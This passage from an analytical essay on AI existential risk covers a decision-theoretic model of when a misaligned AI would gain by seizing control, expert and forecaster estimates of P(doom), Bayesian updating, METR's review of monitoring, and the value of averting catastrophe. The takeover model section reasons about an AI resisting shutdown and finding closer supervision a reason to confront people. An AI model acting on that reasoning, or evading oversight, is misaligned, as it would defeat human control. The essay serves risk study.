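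None of this gives a probability for Carlsmith's premises. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), a study of a language model at different stages of training, reasonably argues that the critics have changed what defenders of the concern need to show with evidence, but have not removed the concern.

### When a takeover would pay

Even an AI that wants power has to decide whether taking it is worth the cost. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models this choice for an AI that earns one unit of reward in every time step while it is running. The model has three parameters:

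- The discount factor γ is the value to the AI of a reward one step from now, compared with the same reward today. At 0.99, each step of delay makes a reward worth 1% less.
- The shutdown probability p is the chance in each step that people permanently switch the AI off, as long as they are still able to.
- The cost C is what the AI loses by confronting people, measured in steps of reward.

If the AI accepts human control, its expected total reward is 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)). If it takes over immediately, it pays C, earns nothing in the first step, and then collects its reward forever, for a total of γ/(1 − γ) − C. A takeover therefore pays if C is below the threshold

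C* = γ/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − p))

With γ = 0.99 and p = 1%, taking over is worth 99 minus whatever reward the AI loses by doing so, and accepting control is worth 50.25. The AI gains by taking over if that loss is less than 48.75 steps of reward. The table shows the effect of changing one parameter at a time.

| Discount factor | Shutdown probability per step | Highest cost worth paying |
|---|---|---|
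| 0.99 | 1% | 48.75 |
| 0.999 | 1% | 908 |
| 0.9 | 1% | None (−0.17) |
| 0.99 | 10% | 89.8 |
| 0.99 | 0.1% | 8.0 |

The threshold depends most on the discount factor. Making the AI ten times more patient, by moving γ from 0.99 to 0.999, raises the threshold almost 19-fold, and making it ten times less patient removes the incentive altogether. A tenfold rise in the shutdown probability p less than doubles the threshold, which cannot exceed 98 when γ is 0.99, and a tenfold fall cuts it to about a sixth. Closer human supervision can therefore backfire, because an AI that expects people to switch it off has more to gain from stopping them.

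Saklakov's model assumes that every takeover succeeds, and this assumption matters more to the results than any of the three parameters. Suppose instead that a takeover succeeds with probability s and that a failed attempt leads to shutdown. In the first case in the table, an attempt that forfeits no reward is then worth 99s, so it is better than not trying only if s is above 51%. If the attempt forfeits 10 steps of reward, s has to be above 61%. The superforecasters doubted disempowerment largely because they doubted that AI systems would win, and the model cannot address that doubt.

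Saklakov's model also assumes misalignment. Saklakov defines a misaligned AI as one with no objection to harming or disempowering people, and represents an aligned one by making C very large. The paper cites Turner and colleagues for the claim that almost every misaligned AI would have an incentive to take over, but their theorem does not prove this. In one of Saklakov's own examples, a far-sighted, misaligned AI does better by cooperating because it would lose 50 steps of reward in a takeover.

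Someone could turn the threshold into a probability by assigning credences to the parameters. If p is 1%, C is 10, and the discount factor is equally likely to be 0.9, 0.99 or 0.999, there is a two-in-three chance that a takeover would be worthwhile for the AI. But that figure comes almost entirely from the credences, and nobody knows how patient a future AI will be, or whether it will have a stable discount factor.

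### Whether any model could settle the question

All of these models leave out most of the world. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) ask how much a model can leave out and still be informative. They consider the hypothesis that almost any goal would lead to human extinction if an AI pursued it to the extreme, without taking a position on whether the hypothesis is true.

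One argument for existential risk from AI starts from the claim that any attempt to specify human values will be imperfect. An AI with slightly wrong goals would then have a reason to take the world apart for resources, and people need that world to survive. The AI might also kill people to stop them from interfering. Restrictions on its actions would fail because a powerful enough AI would find a way around them.

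To explain what a useful model needs, they imagine that Alice has aimed a rocket at the Moon. Bob expects it to miss because the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket arrives. A model that tests Bob's argument can be inaccurate in many ways, but it has to let the Moon move. By the same reasoning, a model that tests the argument about extinction has to meet several conditions:

- The things people care about, such as happiness and harm, are not basic labels in the model.
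- The AI can change or dismantle almost anything.
- Some outcomes represent human extinction.
- The AI has at least one realistic way around restrictions, such as using other people, copying itself, tampering with the restrictions or doing something its designers did not foresee.

The model's builders must also have tried to make it reasonably accurate.

Simple models fail these conditions. In the railway junction model, the AI can set the switches but cannot dismantle the track. In Saklakov's model, "confront" is a single action that works by definition, much like the "help" and "harm" actions in the model that Kovarik and colleagues give as an extreme example of an uninformative one.

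A rigorous theoretical answer also requires that experts can find the AI's near-optimal strategies and prove that they are near-optimal. Experts can do this for some versions of poker, but not for the real world, which meets all the other conditions. Each condition seems to make a model harder to solve, so Kovarik and colleagues suspect that a model meeting all of them would be too complex to analyze. Experiments may not help either, because a convincing test might require building the kind of AI that people are worried about. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that extinction from AI might be "invisible" to existing scientific methods, whether or not the danger is real.

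That conclusion is a conjecture, since they have not proved that every informative model is too hard to solve. They also give two reasons for hope. The hypothesis is about unlimited optimization, which real systems may never achieve, and researchers may be able to split the question into parts simple enough to study separately, as in the work on imperfect proxies. Someone would then have to judge how the parts depend on one another, as Carlsmith did for his six premises.

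## What surveys, forecasters and new evidence say about the risk

Formal models don't specify the probabilities, so people who need a number usually ask experts or forecasters. The answers range from far below 1% to about 50%, depending heavily on who answers and exactly what the question covers.

### Surveys of AI researchers

The most quoted survey dates from 2023, when the research group AI Impacts invited about 20,000 AI researchers and 2,778 took part. Katja Grace and colleagues published the results in 2024 as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In one question, they asked how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is about three times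 the median because a minority gave very high answers. An analyst who multiplies a loss by the mean therefore gets about three times the expected loss of one who uses the median.

Other respondents got different versions of the question. One added a deadline of 100 years, and the mean answer was 14.4%. Grey and Segerie cite this figure as the risk of extinction, although the question also covered disempowerment. Another version asked only about catastrophes caused by people's inability to control AI, and the median answer was 10%. A catastrophe with one particular cause can't be more likely than a catastrophe with any cause, so the higher figure probably comes from the wording.

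Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions because many of them took the perspective of people who already believe in existential risk, Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported. If many skeptics reacted as he did, the results are too high. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, everyone who completed the survey answered two questions about outcomes like extinction, and all four versions of these questions got similar answers. One badly worded question is therefore unlikely to have produced the 5%, but this doesn't address Dietterich's objection, since all four versions raised the idea of extinction.

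Researchers at University College London avoided this problem by asking more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concludes from the answers that AI researchers are mostly not concerned about that threat. The two surveys are compatible, because someone can worry most about misinformation, which is already here, and still give extinction a 5% chance.

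The choice of respondents can matter even more than the wording. The organizers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience nearly the same question beforehand, and the mean answer was 50.5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the difference partly to self-selection, since people who worry about AI are more likely to attend an event about its dangers.

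In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for beliefs that could explain why experts' risk estimates differ. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a large machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. Their answers fell into two clusters. People in one cluster saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own and that people can always turn them off. People in the other saw AI as an uncontrollable agent and expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. Of all respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both.

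The least concerned respondents also knew the least about AI safety. Instrumental convergence is the idea behind several of Carlsmith's premises, and 63% of the sample had never heard of it or knew only the name. Field suggests starting by explaining such concepts. But the causation could run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. And some philosophers who know the concept well reject the argument.

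Two more recent surveys address concerns about AI but do not estimate P(doom). Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. That is an opinion about policy, which someone could hold because they fear for jobs or think even a 1% risk is too high. *Prioritizing risks from AI* asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk, and they gave 18 of them a more than 10% chance each of causing a catastrophe within five years. The threshold for a catastrophe was a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or some comparable intangible harm, so it would include a disaster like Hurricane Katrina, which cost more than $100 billion.

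*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes asking 241 models from 33 developers the 2023 question. The models learned from human writing, including the surveys and years of argument about them, so their agreement with people adds little independent evidence.

### Tournaments and panels

Forecasting tournaments give participants more time, precise definitions and a reason to be accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which the psychologist Philip Tetlock helped set up, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to Hadshar, who summarized its AI results with the institute, the participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various risks. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade one another.

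The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) describes an early round with 277 experts, including computer scientists, economists, people from industry and think-tank researchers. In September 2026, FRI added a dashboard of forecasts by four leading AI models, which it introduced in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The table gives each group's median probability that AI causes the outcome by the end of the year shown.

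| Outcome and group | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **More than 10% of humanity dies within five years** | | | |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Experts on the panel, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| AI models, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| **Fewer than 5,000 people remain** | | | |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
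| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' figure for 2100 fell from 12% in 2022 to 5% in 2026, but the two figures come from different groups. The 2022 tournament's experts included researchers who specialize in existential risk, whereas the 2026 panel draws on a much wider range of people, so the drop does not show that experts became less worried. The table also shows that estimates depend heavily on which outcome is being forecast. In 2022, both groups thought a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity was at least four times as likely as near-extinction. Neither outcome includes a future in which people survive but AI permanently controls them.

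Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to reward the forecaster, so FRI paid participants for predicting what the other forecasters would say. The participants who did this best gave lower estimates of the risk. Among the experts, the top fifth at this task put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.24%, compared with 3% for all the experts. This is weak evidence for the lower number, since that fifth had only five people. It is also weak because superforecasters did well mainly by predicting the answers of other superforecasters, many of whom had discussed forecasting with each other for years.

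On questions with known answers, both groups underestimated progress in AI. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that in late summer 2025 the median expert on the new panel gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. These are famous mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize. About a year later, OpenAI published a solution to one of them, on the equations of fluid flow, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). The 60% forecast counts as correct, but it implies only about a 6% chance each year if the yearly chance is constant.

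These errors don't imply that the forecasters' estimates of extinction are wrong by a similar amount. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters raised their estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1% when they assumed that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. They gave 3% for extinction by 2200 on the same assumption. Experts raised their estimate for 2100 from 2% to 6%, and gave 7% for 2200. Someone who thinks the superforecasters were wrong only about the speed of AI would therefore multiply their estimate for 2100 by about four. To reach the experts' 6%, that person would also need a different view of what advanced AI would do.

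The panel's latest estimates also depend on the speed of progress. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked its experts to consider two scenarios. By 2030, AI is only a capable assistant in the slow scenario, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median probability of AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2100 was 2% in the slow scenario and 10% in the rapid one. For 2030, the figures were 0.08% and 1%. An expert who is confident of rapid progress should therefore use a probability closer to 10% than to the unconditional 5%.

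Superforecasters gave a 70% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cost $100 billion, compared with 62% from experts and 35% from the public. When they reviewed Carlsmith's premises, superforecasters also expected large accidents but doubted that one would grow into a takeover.

### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, FRI tested whether people on the two sides would agree if they talked for longer. It recruited 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, most of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Members of opposite groups met for moderated video calls every two weeks, summarized each other's views and looked for questions whose answers might change their minds.

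Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, give these estimates of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100:

| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians narrowed slightly, from 250-fold to 167-fold, but the skeptics' mean fell and the ratio between the two groups' means stayed at about 52. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates gave the public and political reaction to GPT-4 as the reason, so even this movement had little to do with the skeptics' arguments.

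FRI defined existential catastrophe much more narrowly than most people in this debate do. Its definition required either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy below $1 trillion a year. A prosperous world that AI ruled forever would not count. Josh Rosenberg explained in *All of Jhrosenberg's Comments + Replies*, a page of his forum posts, that the team had wanted a definition closer to Ord's but could not find satisfactory criteria for a permanent dystopia. Concerned participants would presumably have given higher figures under the broader definition.

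Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain the disagreement. Their forecasts of whether powerful AI will arrive by 2100 do not seem to explain it either, since the median was 90% among the skeptics and 88% among the concerned group. They disagreed far more about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, which the median concerned participant expected by 2045 and the median skeptic by 2450. Over the next thousand years, the skeptics gave a 30% chance to a set of very bad outcomes from AI, such as extinction or the loss of half the population, and the concerned group gave 40%. For someone who cares about the distant future, the two groups' forecasts are therefore much closer than the figures of 0.12% and 20% suggest.

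The groups also trusted different kinds of evidence. Skeptics doubted long theoretical arguments and started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. Concerned participants started from the many species that died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on theory, since the historical record can only support the other side. Someone replied that this was probably the explanation, but an argument that doesn't persuade people with good forecasting records is probably not good enough.

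The participants and staff proposed about 250 questions that would have an answer by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. A yes would worry the skeptics and a no would reassure the concerned group, but for the median pair of opponents, learning the answer would reduce a gap of 22.7 percentage points by only about 1.2 points on average.

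Otherwise the two groups mostly cared about different questions. Progress in alignment research mattered most to the concerned group, while the skeptics wanted to know about new lethal technologies and real cases of AI seeking power in harmful ways. Neither group expected to learn much from AI's effects on the economy over the next few years. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a separate FRI project, produced 75 informative questions from interviews with 24 experts and superforecasters.

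### Whether the numbers mean anything

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger said that AI has a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade, which restarted an old argument about whether anyone can know such a thing. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objected that the public takes "10%" from a senior researcher as an expert estimate, although it isn't based on any data, model or observation. Geoffrey Hinton, who has given 10–20% himself, told CNN that anyone who offers such a number is "just giving you their gut feeling" (quoted in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, Scribner, 2026).

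The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They argue that there are three grounds for trusting a forecast and that P(doom) has none of them. The first is a reference class, such as the millions of similar drivers an insurer uses to estimate the chance of a car crash, but extinction by AI has no such class. The second is a well-tested theory, like the one astronomers use to predict eclipses, and nobody has one for how advanced AI will behave. The third is the forecaster's own judgment, which people can trust only if the forecaster has a good record on similar questions, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no forecaster has one.

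Superforecasters have good records, but mostly on questions that resolve within two years and have fairly even odds. Such a record is weak evidence of accuracy on very small probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.1% to each of 100 unrelated events whose true probability is 1%. There is a 37% chance that none of them happens, in which case the forecaster will look accurate despite being wrong by a factor of ten. Exposing the error reliably would take several hundred resolved forecasts. The same difficulty applies to people who put the risk from AI at 10%, since there is no long list of comparable catastrophes on which to test their forecasts.

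Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, questions how useful these probabilities are. Harford describes a maker of mainframe computers that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but did not consider that laptops and game consoles might supply it. Even a perfect forecast of demand would not have stopped the company from planning for the wrong products. Similarly, a government that knew P(doom) was 10% would still not know whether to prepare for engineered diseases or for AI systems that escape control. Harford suspects that people often quote such figures to get attention or make conversation.

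The usual reply to both Gold and Shendruk is that decisions imply probabilities anyway, so leaving out the number only makes the judgment behind it harder to criticize. Gold would prefer that researchers simply warn people about serious risks, but one listener could take "serious" to mean 0.1% and another 30%. Tetlock began scoring forecasts because experts who spoke vaguely could never be proved wrong.

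A decision usually depends only on whether a probability is above or below some threshold, so people with very different estimates can agree on what to do. In FRI's tournament, superforecasters' and experts' estimates of the risk of extinction differed by a factor of eight, but both groups gave AI the largest share when they divided an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent existential catastrophes. One skeptic in the 2023 project saw no difference for policy between a 1% and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity dies, because both "easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'".

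Narayanan and Kapoor accept that governments have to act under uncertainty, and they recommend policies that would be worthwhile across a wide range of risk estimates, including very low ones. That seems right where such policies exist. Where the best choice depends on whether the risk is 0.1% or 10%, their argument shows that governments should have little confidence in either number, but not which policy they should choose.

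### How new evidence should change an estimate

Even a credence that began as a guess can respond to evidence in a disciplined way. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if doom is coming ÷ its probability if not)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. A credence of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. If someone then sees evidence twice as likely in doomed worlds as in safe ones, the odds become 2 to 9, which is a probability of 2/11, or 18%. The table applies three likelihood ratios to different starting probabilities, including the final medians of the skeptics and the concerned group.

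| Starting credence | Ratio of ½ | Ratio of 2 | Ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | 0.06% | 0.24% | 1.2% |
| 5% | 2.6% | 9.5% | 34% |
| 10% | 5.3% | 18% | 53% |
| 20% | 11% | 33% | 71% |

This helps explain why argument and news have not brought the two sides together. If both accept the same likelihood ratio, their odds change by the same factor, and the concerned group's odds remain about 200 times the skeptics'. Evidence that raises the concerned group's estimate from 20% to 71% raises the skeptics' only to 1.2%.

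An alarming event may also carry little information. Suppose someone who puts the risk at 10% thinks the chance that AI agents will at some point break into other companies' computers is 90% in doomed worlds and 60% in safe ones. If a break-in happens, the likelihood ratio is only 1.5, and the estimate rises to 14%. If none ever happens, the ratio is 0.25, and the estimate falls to 2.7%. Weighted by their chances of 63% and 37%, the two results average to the original 10%.

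The credences a person might hold later, weighted by their probability, must average to the credence they hold now, because otherwise they should already have changed their mind. Rosenberg and colleagues use this rule to show how little the skeptics could expect their estimates to move. Someone at 0.1% cannot consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that their estimate will later exceed 1%. The rule also applies to concerned people who expect every future incident to confirm their fears. If they are sure that bad news is coming, their estimate should already include it.

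### What METR's review implies about later systems

On October 20, 2026, METR published a review of part of a risk report by Anthropic. The company had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. METR's best guess was that this was true, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

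For a decision about the models of July 2026, the reason for the low risk hardly matters. For an estimate covering the next decade, it matters a great deal. If a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, it will cause none whether or not its aims are dangerous. Suppose a low rating for today's models is certain in safe worlds and 95% likely in doomed ones. Someone who starts at 10% should then go down only to 9.5%. If the models had been capable of taking over, had had many chances and had left them all alone, the result might have been only 30% as likely in doomed worlds as in safe ones, and the same person should go down to 3.2%. (All of these likelihoods are invented.)

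METR's doubts about monitoring and testing can raise the estimate instead. A reader who had assumed that Anthropic's safeguards were strong might think weak safeguards are 1.5 times as likely in doomed worlds, even after allowing for the low rating. Multiplying this ratio by the 0.95 for the low rating gives 1.43, which raises the reader's estimate from 10% to about 14%. So a review that finds the present risk low can reasonably make a reader more worried about the future. Someone who already expected weak safeguards would barely change their estimate.

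How much a safe year lowers someone's estimate of the risk also depends on when they expected the danger to begin. If they spread a 10% risk evenly over ten years, learning that the first year is safe lowers the total to about 9%. The estimate stays at 10% if they always thought the danger would begin only with much more capable systems.

Experts disagree about how long limited capability will keep the risk low. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Scribner cites, also found today's systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control. But Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Paul Christiano, when he joined OpenAI's board in September, said he shared fears of a rapid cycle in which AI improves itself. By November, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he thought AI systems might be able to take over within 6 to 12 months.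 If Christiano is right, the main reason for METR's reassuring conclusion could disappear by late 2027. The median expert on FRI's panel gave a catastrophe by 2030 a 1% chance even if AI progressed rapidly, and so evidently expected much more time.

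## How much value a catastrophe would destroy

Calculating the expected loss from a catastrophe requires both its probability and a judgment about how much value it would destroy. Estimates of that value can differ by a factor of trillions, mainly because people disagree about whose lives count and how long humanity would otherwise last.

### Whose losses count

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with a war that kills everyone. The second war causes only about 1% more deaths, but Parfit thought it many times worse because nobody would ever live, discover or create anything again.

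Bostrom (2026) names the two ways of counting in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The person-affecting standard counts only the interests of people who already exist, while the impersonal standard also counts those of all the future people whose existence depends on what we do.

On the person-affecting standard, the loss from extinction is enormous but limited. Bostrom puts the average remaining life of people alive today at about 40 years, so extinction tomorrow would deprive them of about 332 billion years of life (8.3 billion people × 40 years). A government could convert this loss into money using the value it already places on a statistical life.

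The best-known impersonal estimate is in Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003). It starts from the roughly 10¹³ stars in the Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy. If each star supported ten billion people, 10²³ people could live there at once, 12 trillion times the present population. If people could live as simulations on computers powered by the stars, the supercluster could support about 10³⁸ lives per century. Bostrom concluded that, for a utilitarian, lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth delaying the settlement of space by more than ten million years.

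The two standards can therefore assign very different values to a small reduction in risk. If only existing people count, cutting the probability of extinction by one in a trillion saves less than a hundredth of a life in expectation. If future people also count and survival would lead to the settlement of a supercluster, the same cut saves an expected 100 billion lives for every century the settlement lasts.

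Rethink Priorities' *Charting the precipice* (2023) points out that someone who gives each future life 1% of the weight of a present one could still find the future immensely valuable, because there could be so many future lives. A discount that grows with time has a much larger effect. At 1% a year, a life 1,000 years from now counts for about 1/21,000 of a life today, and an endless future in which every year is as good as this one is worth only 100 times this year. Someone who judges the world by the average quality of its lives, rather than the total, sees no value in adding more lives of the same quality.

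### A future with constant risk

The figures in *Astronomical Waste* assume that humanity survives long enough to settle the galaxies. *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction* (Ord 2014) presented a simple model in which the value of reducing existential risk is "large, but not overwhelming". Adamczewski and then Thorstad developed the model further.

Suppose that each century humanity survives is worth v, that each century carries the same risk r of extinction, and that nothing after extinction has any value. Let W be the expected value of the future. With probability 1 − r humanity survives this century, which adds v and leaves it facing the same prospects as before, again worth W:

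W = (1 − r) × (v + W)

Solving for W gives

W = v(1 − r)/r

If the risk is 20% per century, the future is worth only 4v, or four centuries like this one. If the risk is 0.1% per century, the future is worth 999v.

Now suppose that some measure cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. A humanity that survives has gained v and still has W ahead of it, which makes v + v(1 − r)/r = v/r. The measure is therefore worth

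f × r × v/r = f × v

The result does not depend on the risk r, so halving a 20% risk and halving a 2% risk are both worth half a century. Halving the larger risk is ten times as likely to save humanity, but saving it is worth a tenth as much, because a humanity that faces a 20% risk every century will probably not last long anyway.

Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, uses the model to argue that a higher risk makes protection more valuable only under further assumptions, contrary to what many people think. If a measure removes a fixed number of percentage points instead of a fixed fraction of the risk, a higher risk even makes it less valuable. Removing 0.1 percentage points is worth 0.005v when the risk is 20% and 0.5v when it is 0.2%.

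Even a small fraction of v can be large, because a century at today's population contains 830 billion years of life. In Gowers's example, a cut from 10% to 9.9% removes 1% of the risk, so it is worth 0.01v, or 8.3 billion years of life. The same cut is worth 332 million years if we count only the remaining years of people alive today. Including future generations therefore raises the value by a factor of 25, whereas the supercluster figures would raise it by a factor of trillions.

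The result also holds under more ambitious assumptions about how much people can reduce risk. Removing all risk for the next ten centuries is worth exactly 10v. If the risk is 20% per century, cutting it by 10% in every future century is worth 0.56v, and even cutting it by 90% is worth only 45v.

Later centuries may be worth more than this one because they will have more people or better lives. If value grows linearly, the tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as this one. With quadratic growth it is worth 100 times as much, and with cubic growth 1,000 times. Cubic growth would fit a civilization that spreads through space at a steady speed in all directions. The table shows the value of cutting this century's risk by 10%.

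| Growth in value | Risk of 20% per century | Risk of 2% | Risk of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linear | 0.5v | 5v | 50v |
| Quadratic | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v |
| Cubic | 60.5v | 73,505v | 75 million v |

Growth raises every figure, but it raises them most when the risk is low. Under cubic growth, someone who puts the risk at 20% values the cut in risk about a millionth as much as someone who puts it at 0.2%. Thorstad also doubts that cubic growth is realistic, because demographers expect the population to shrink and expansion into space would have to begin soon to make much difference.

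### The time of perils

A high risk now is compatible with a long future if the risk soon falls. The astronomer Carl Sagan imagined that many civilizations pass through a "time of perils", when they have the technology to destroy themselves but have not yet learned to control it. In his account, some die out and the others become safe.

Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one. Surviving this century then has an expected value of v + 999v = 1,000v. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, is worth 0.02 × 1,000v = 20v. If the risk stayed at 20% forever, survival would be worth only 5v and the same cut 0.1v, so the assumption about later centuries changes the value of the cut by a factor of 200.

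It also restores the common view that a greater danger deserves more attention. If this century's risk were 2% instead of 20%, the 10% cut would be worth 2v instead of 20v.

The dangerous period might last longer than a century, however. If it lasts N centuries and the future after it is worth S, the gain is

f × v × [1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + f × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × S

The first term cannot exceed f × v, so a very large gain has to come from the second term. That term shrinks quickly as N grows, because humanity also has to survive all the other dangerous centuries. The table again uses a 10% cut in this century's risk and a 20% risk in each dangerous century.

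| Later risk per century | 1 dangerous century | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2v | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 20v | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v |
| 0.01% | 200v | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v |

Thorstad compares this to a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day until a danger passes, and who can then expect a long life. If the danger lasts a weekend, the person has a 64% chance of surviving and should spend heavily to improve those odds. If it lasts a year, they will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the days they have.

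### Whether the risk will fall

The case for enormous stakes depends on the risk falling steeply and soon, by a factor of 200 within a century in the example above. Thorstad sees a tension here, because people who think the present risk is high usually blame powerful new technology, and future technology will probably be even more powerful. He examines three reasons to expect a drop anyway and finds none convincing.

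One is that humanity will grow wiser, as Sagan and Ord both hope. Thorstad complains that they say little about how this would happen or how much it would help, so he tries to fill in the details. If the world's countries united, their government would care about everyone's survival, not just that of one country's citizens. But several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's population, so unification would make survival at most 20 times as important to their governments. A more patient political system would also help, but voters might reject a government much more patient than they are.

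Leopold Aschenbrenner, another of Carlsmith's reviewers, argues on economic grounds that people should spend a growing share of their income on safety as they get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. In his model, the risk first rises and then falls towards zero. Thorstad considers this among the best arguments for a time of perils, but he objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, while the risks that worry people most, from AI and engineered diseases, come from technology. Safety research can itself be dangerous, since a system that deflects asteroids away from Earth could also send them towards it. Finally, the model assumes that society spends the best possible amount on safety, while real countries prefer to let others pay.

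Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts existential risk per century at only one in 10,000 from all natural causes combined, compared with one in six from all sources. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would stop an AI able to take over the Earth. Colonies many light-years apart might be safer, but humanity will not have those for thousands of years.

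These objections leave out AI itself, which may be the main reason people in AI safety expect the risk to fall. Thorstad mentions the idea in a footnote and sets it aside as too complicated for one paper. According to Bostrom, a well-aligned superintelligence could help countries avoid war, counter new biological weapons and steer humanity away from other dangers. If so, the technology that makes this century dangerous could also end the danger, so people who worry mainly about AI have a better answer to these objections than people who worry mainly about, say, engineered diseases.

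The answer still requires a lot to go right. Rethink Priorities lists 18 claims that a strong version of the argument might need, several of them about what happens after people build aligned AI:

- The AI can deal with every other existential risk, including ones nobody has thought of.
- It stops anyone from building a misaligned AI later.
- It stays aligned indefinitely.
- Nobody with bad intentions ever gains control of it.

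Some of these may conflict with other things people want. Preventing anyone from making a biological weapon, for instance, might take more surveillance than they would accept.

If all 18 claims were necessary and independent, and each had a 75% chance of being true, the whole argument would have a 0.56% chance of being true. At 50% each, the chance would be 0.0004%. Rethink Priorities warns that multiplying this way risks the multiple stage fallacy, and many of the claims are obviously related. For example, an AI capable enough to prevent engineered pandemics would probably also be good at stopping rival AIs. Rethink Priorities still considers it reasonable to give the argument a low probability. It also quotes a researcher who thinks humanity has a better than even chance of reaching a lasting state of very low risk.

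People who are unsure can average the two cases. The table shows the value of a 10% cut for someone who divides their credence between a risk that stays at 20% forever and one that falls to 0.1% after this century.

| Credence that the risk falls | Value of the cut |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1v |
| 0.56% | 0.2v |
| 10% | 2.1v |
| 50% | 10v |

Even at 10%, almost all of the value comes from the possibility that the risk falls. *High risk, low reward* therefore gives people a reason to lower their estimate of the stakes, but they would have to be nearly certain that the risk will stay high to lower it to 0.1v. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, quotes Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low probability of surviving for a billion years. If the stakes depend on a very small credence, there is a separate dispute about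 whether to act on them at all.

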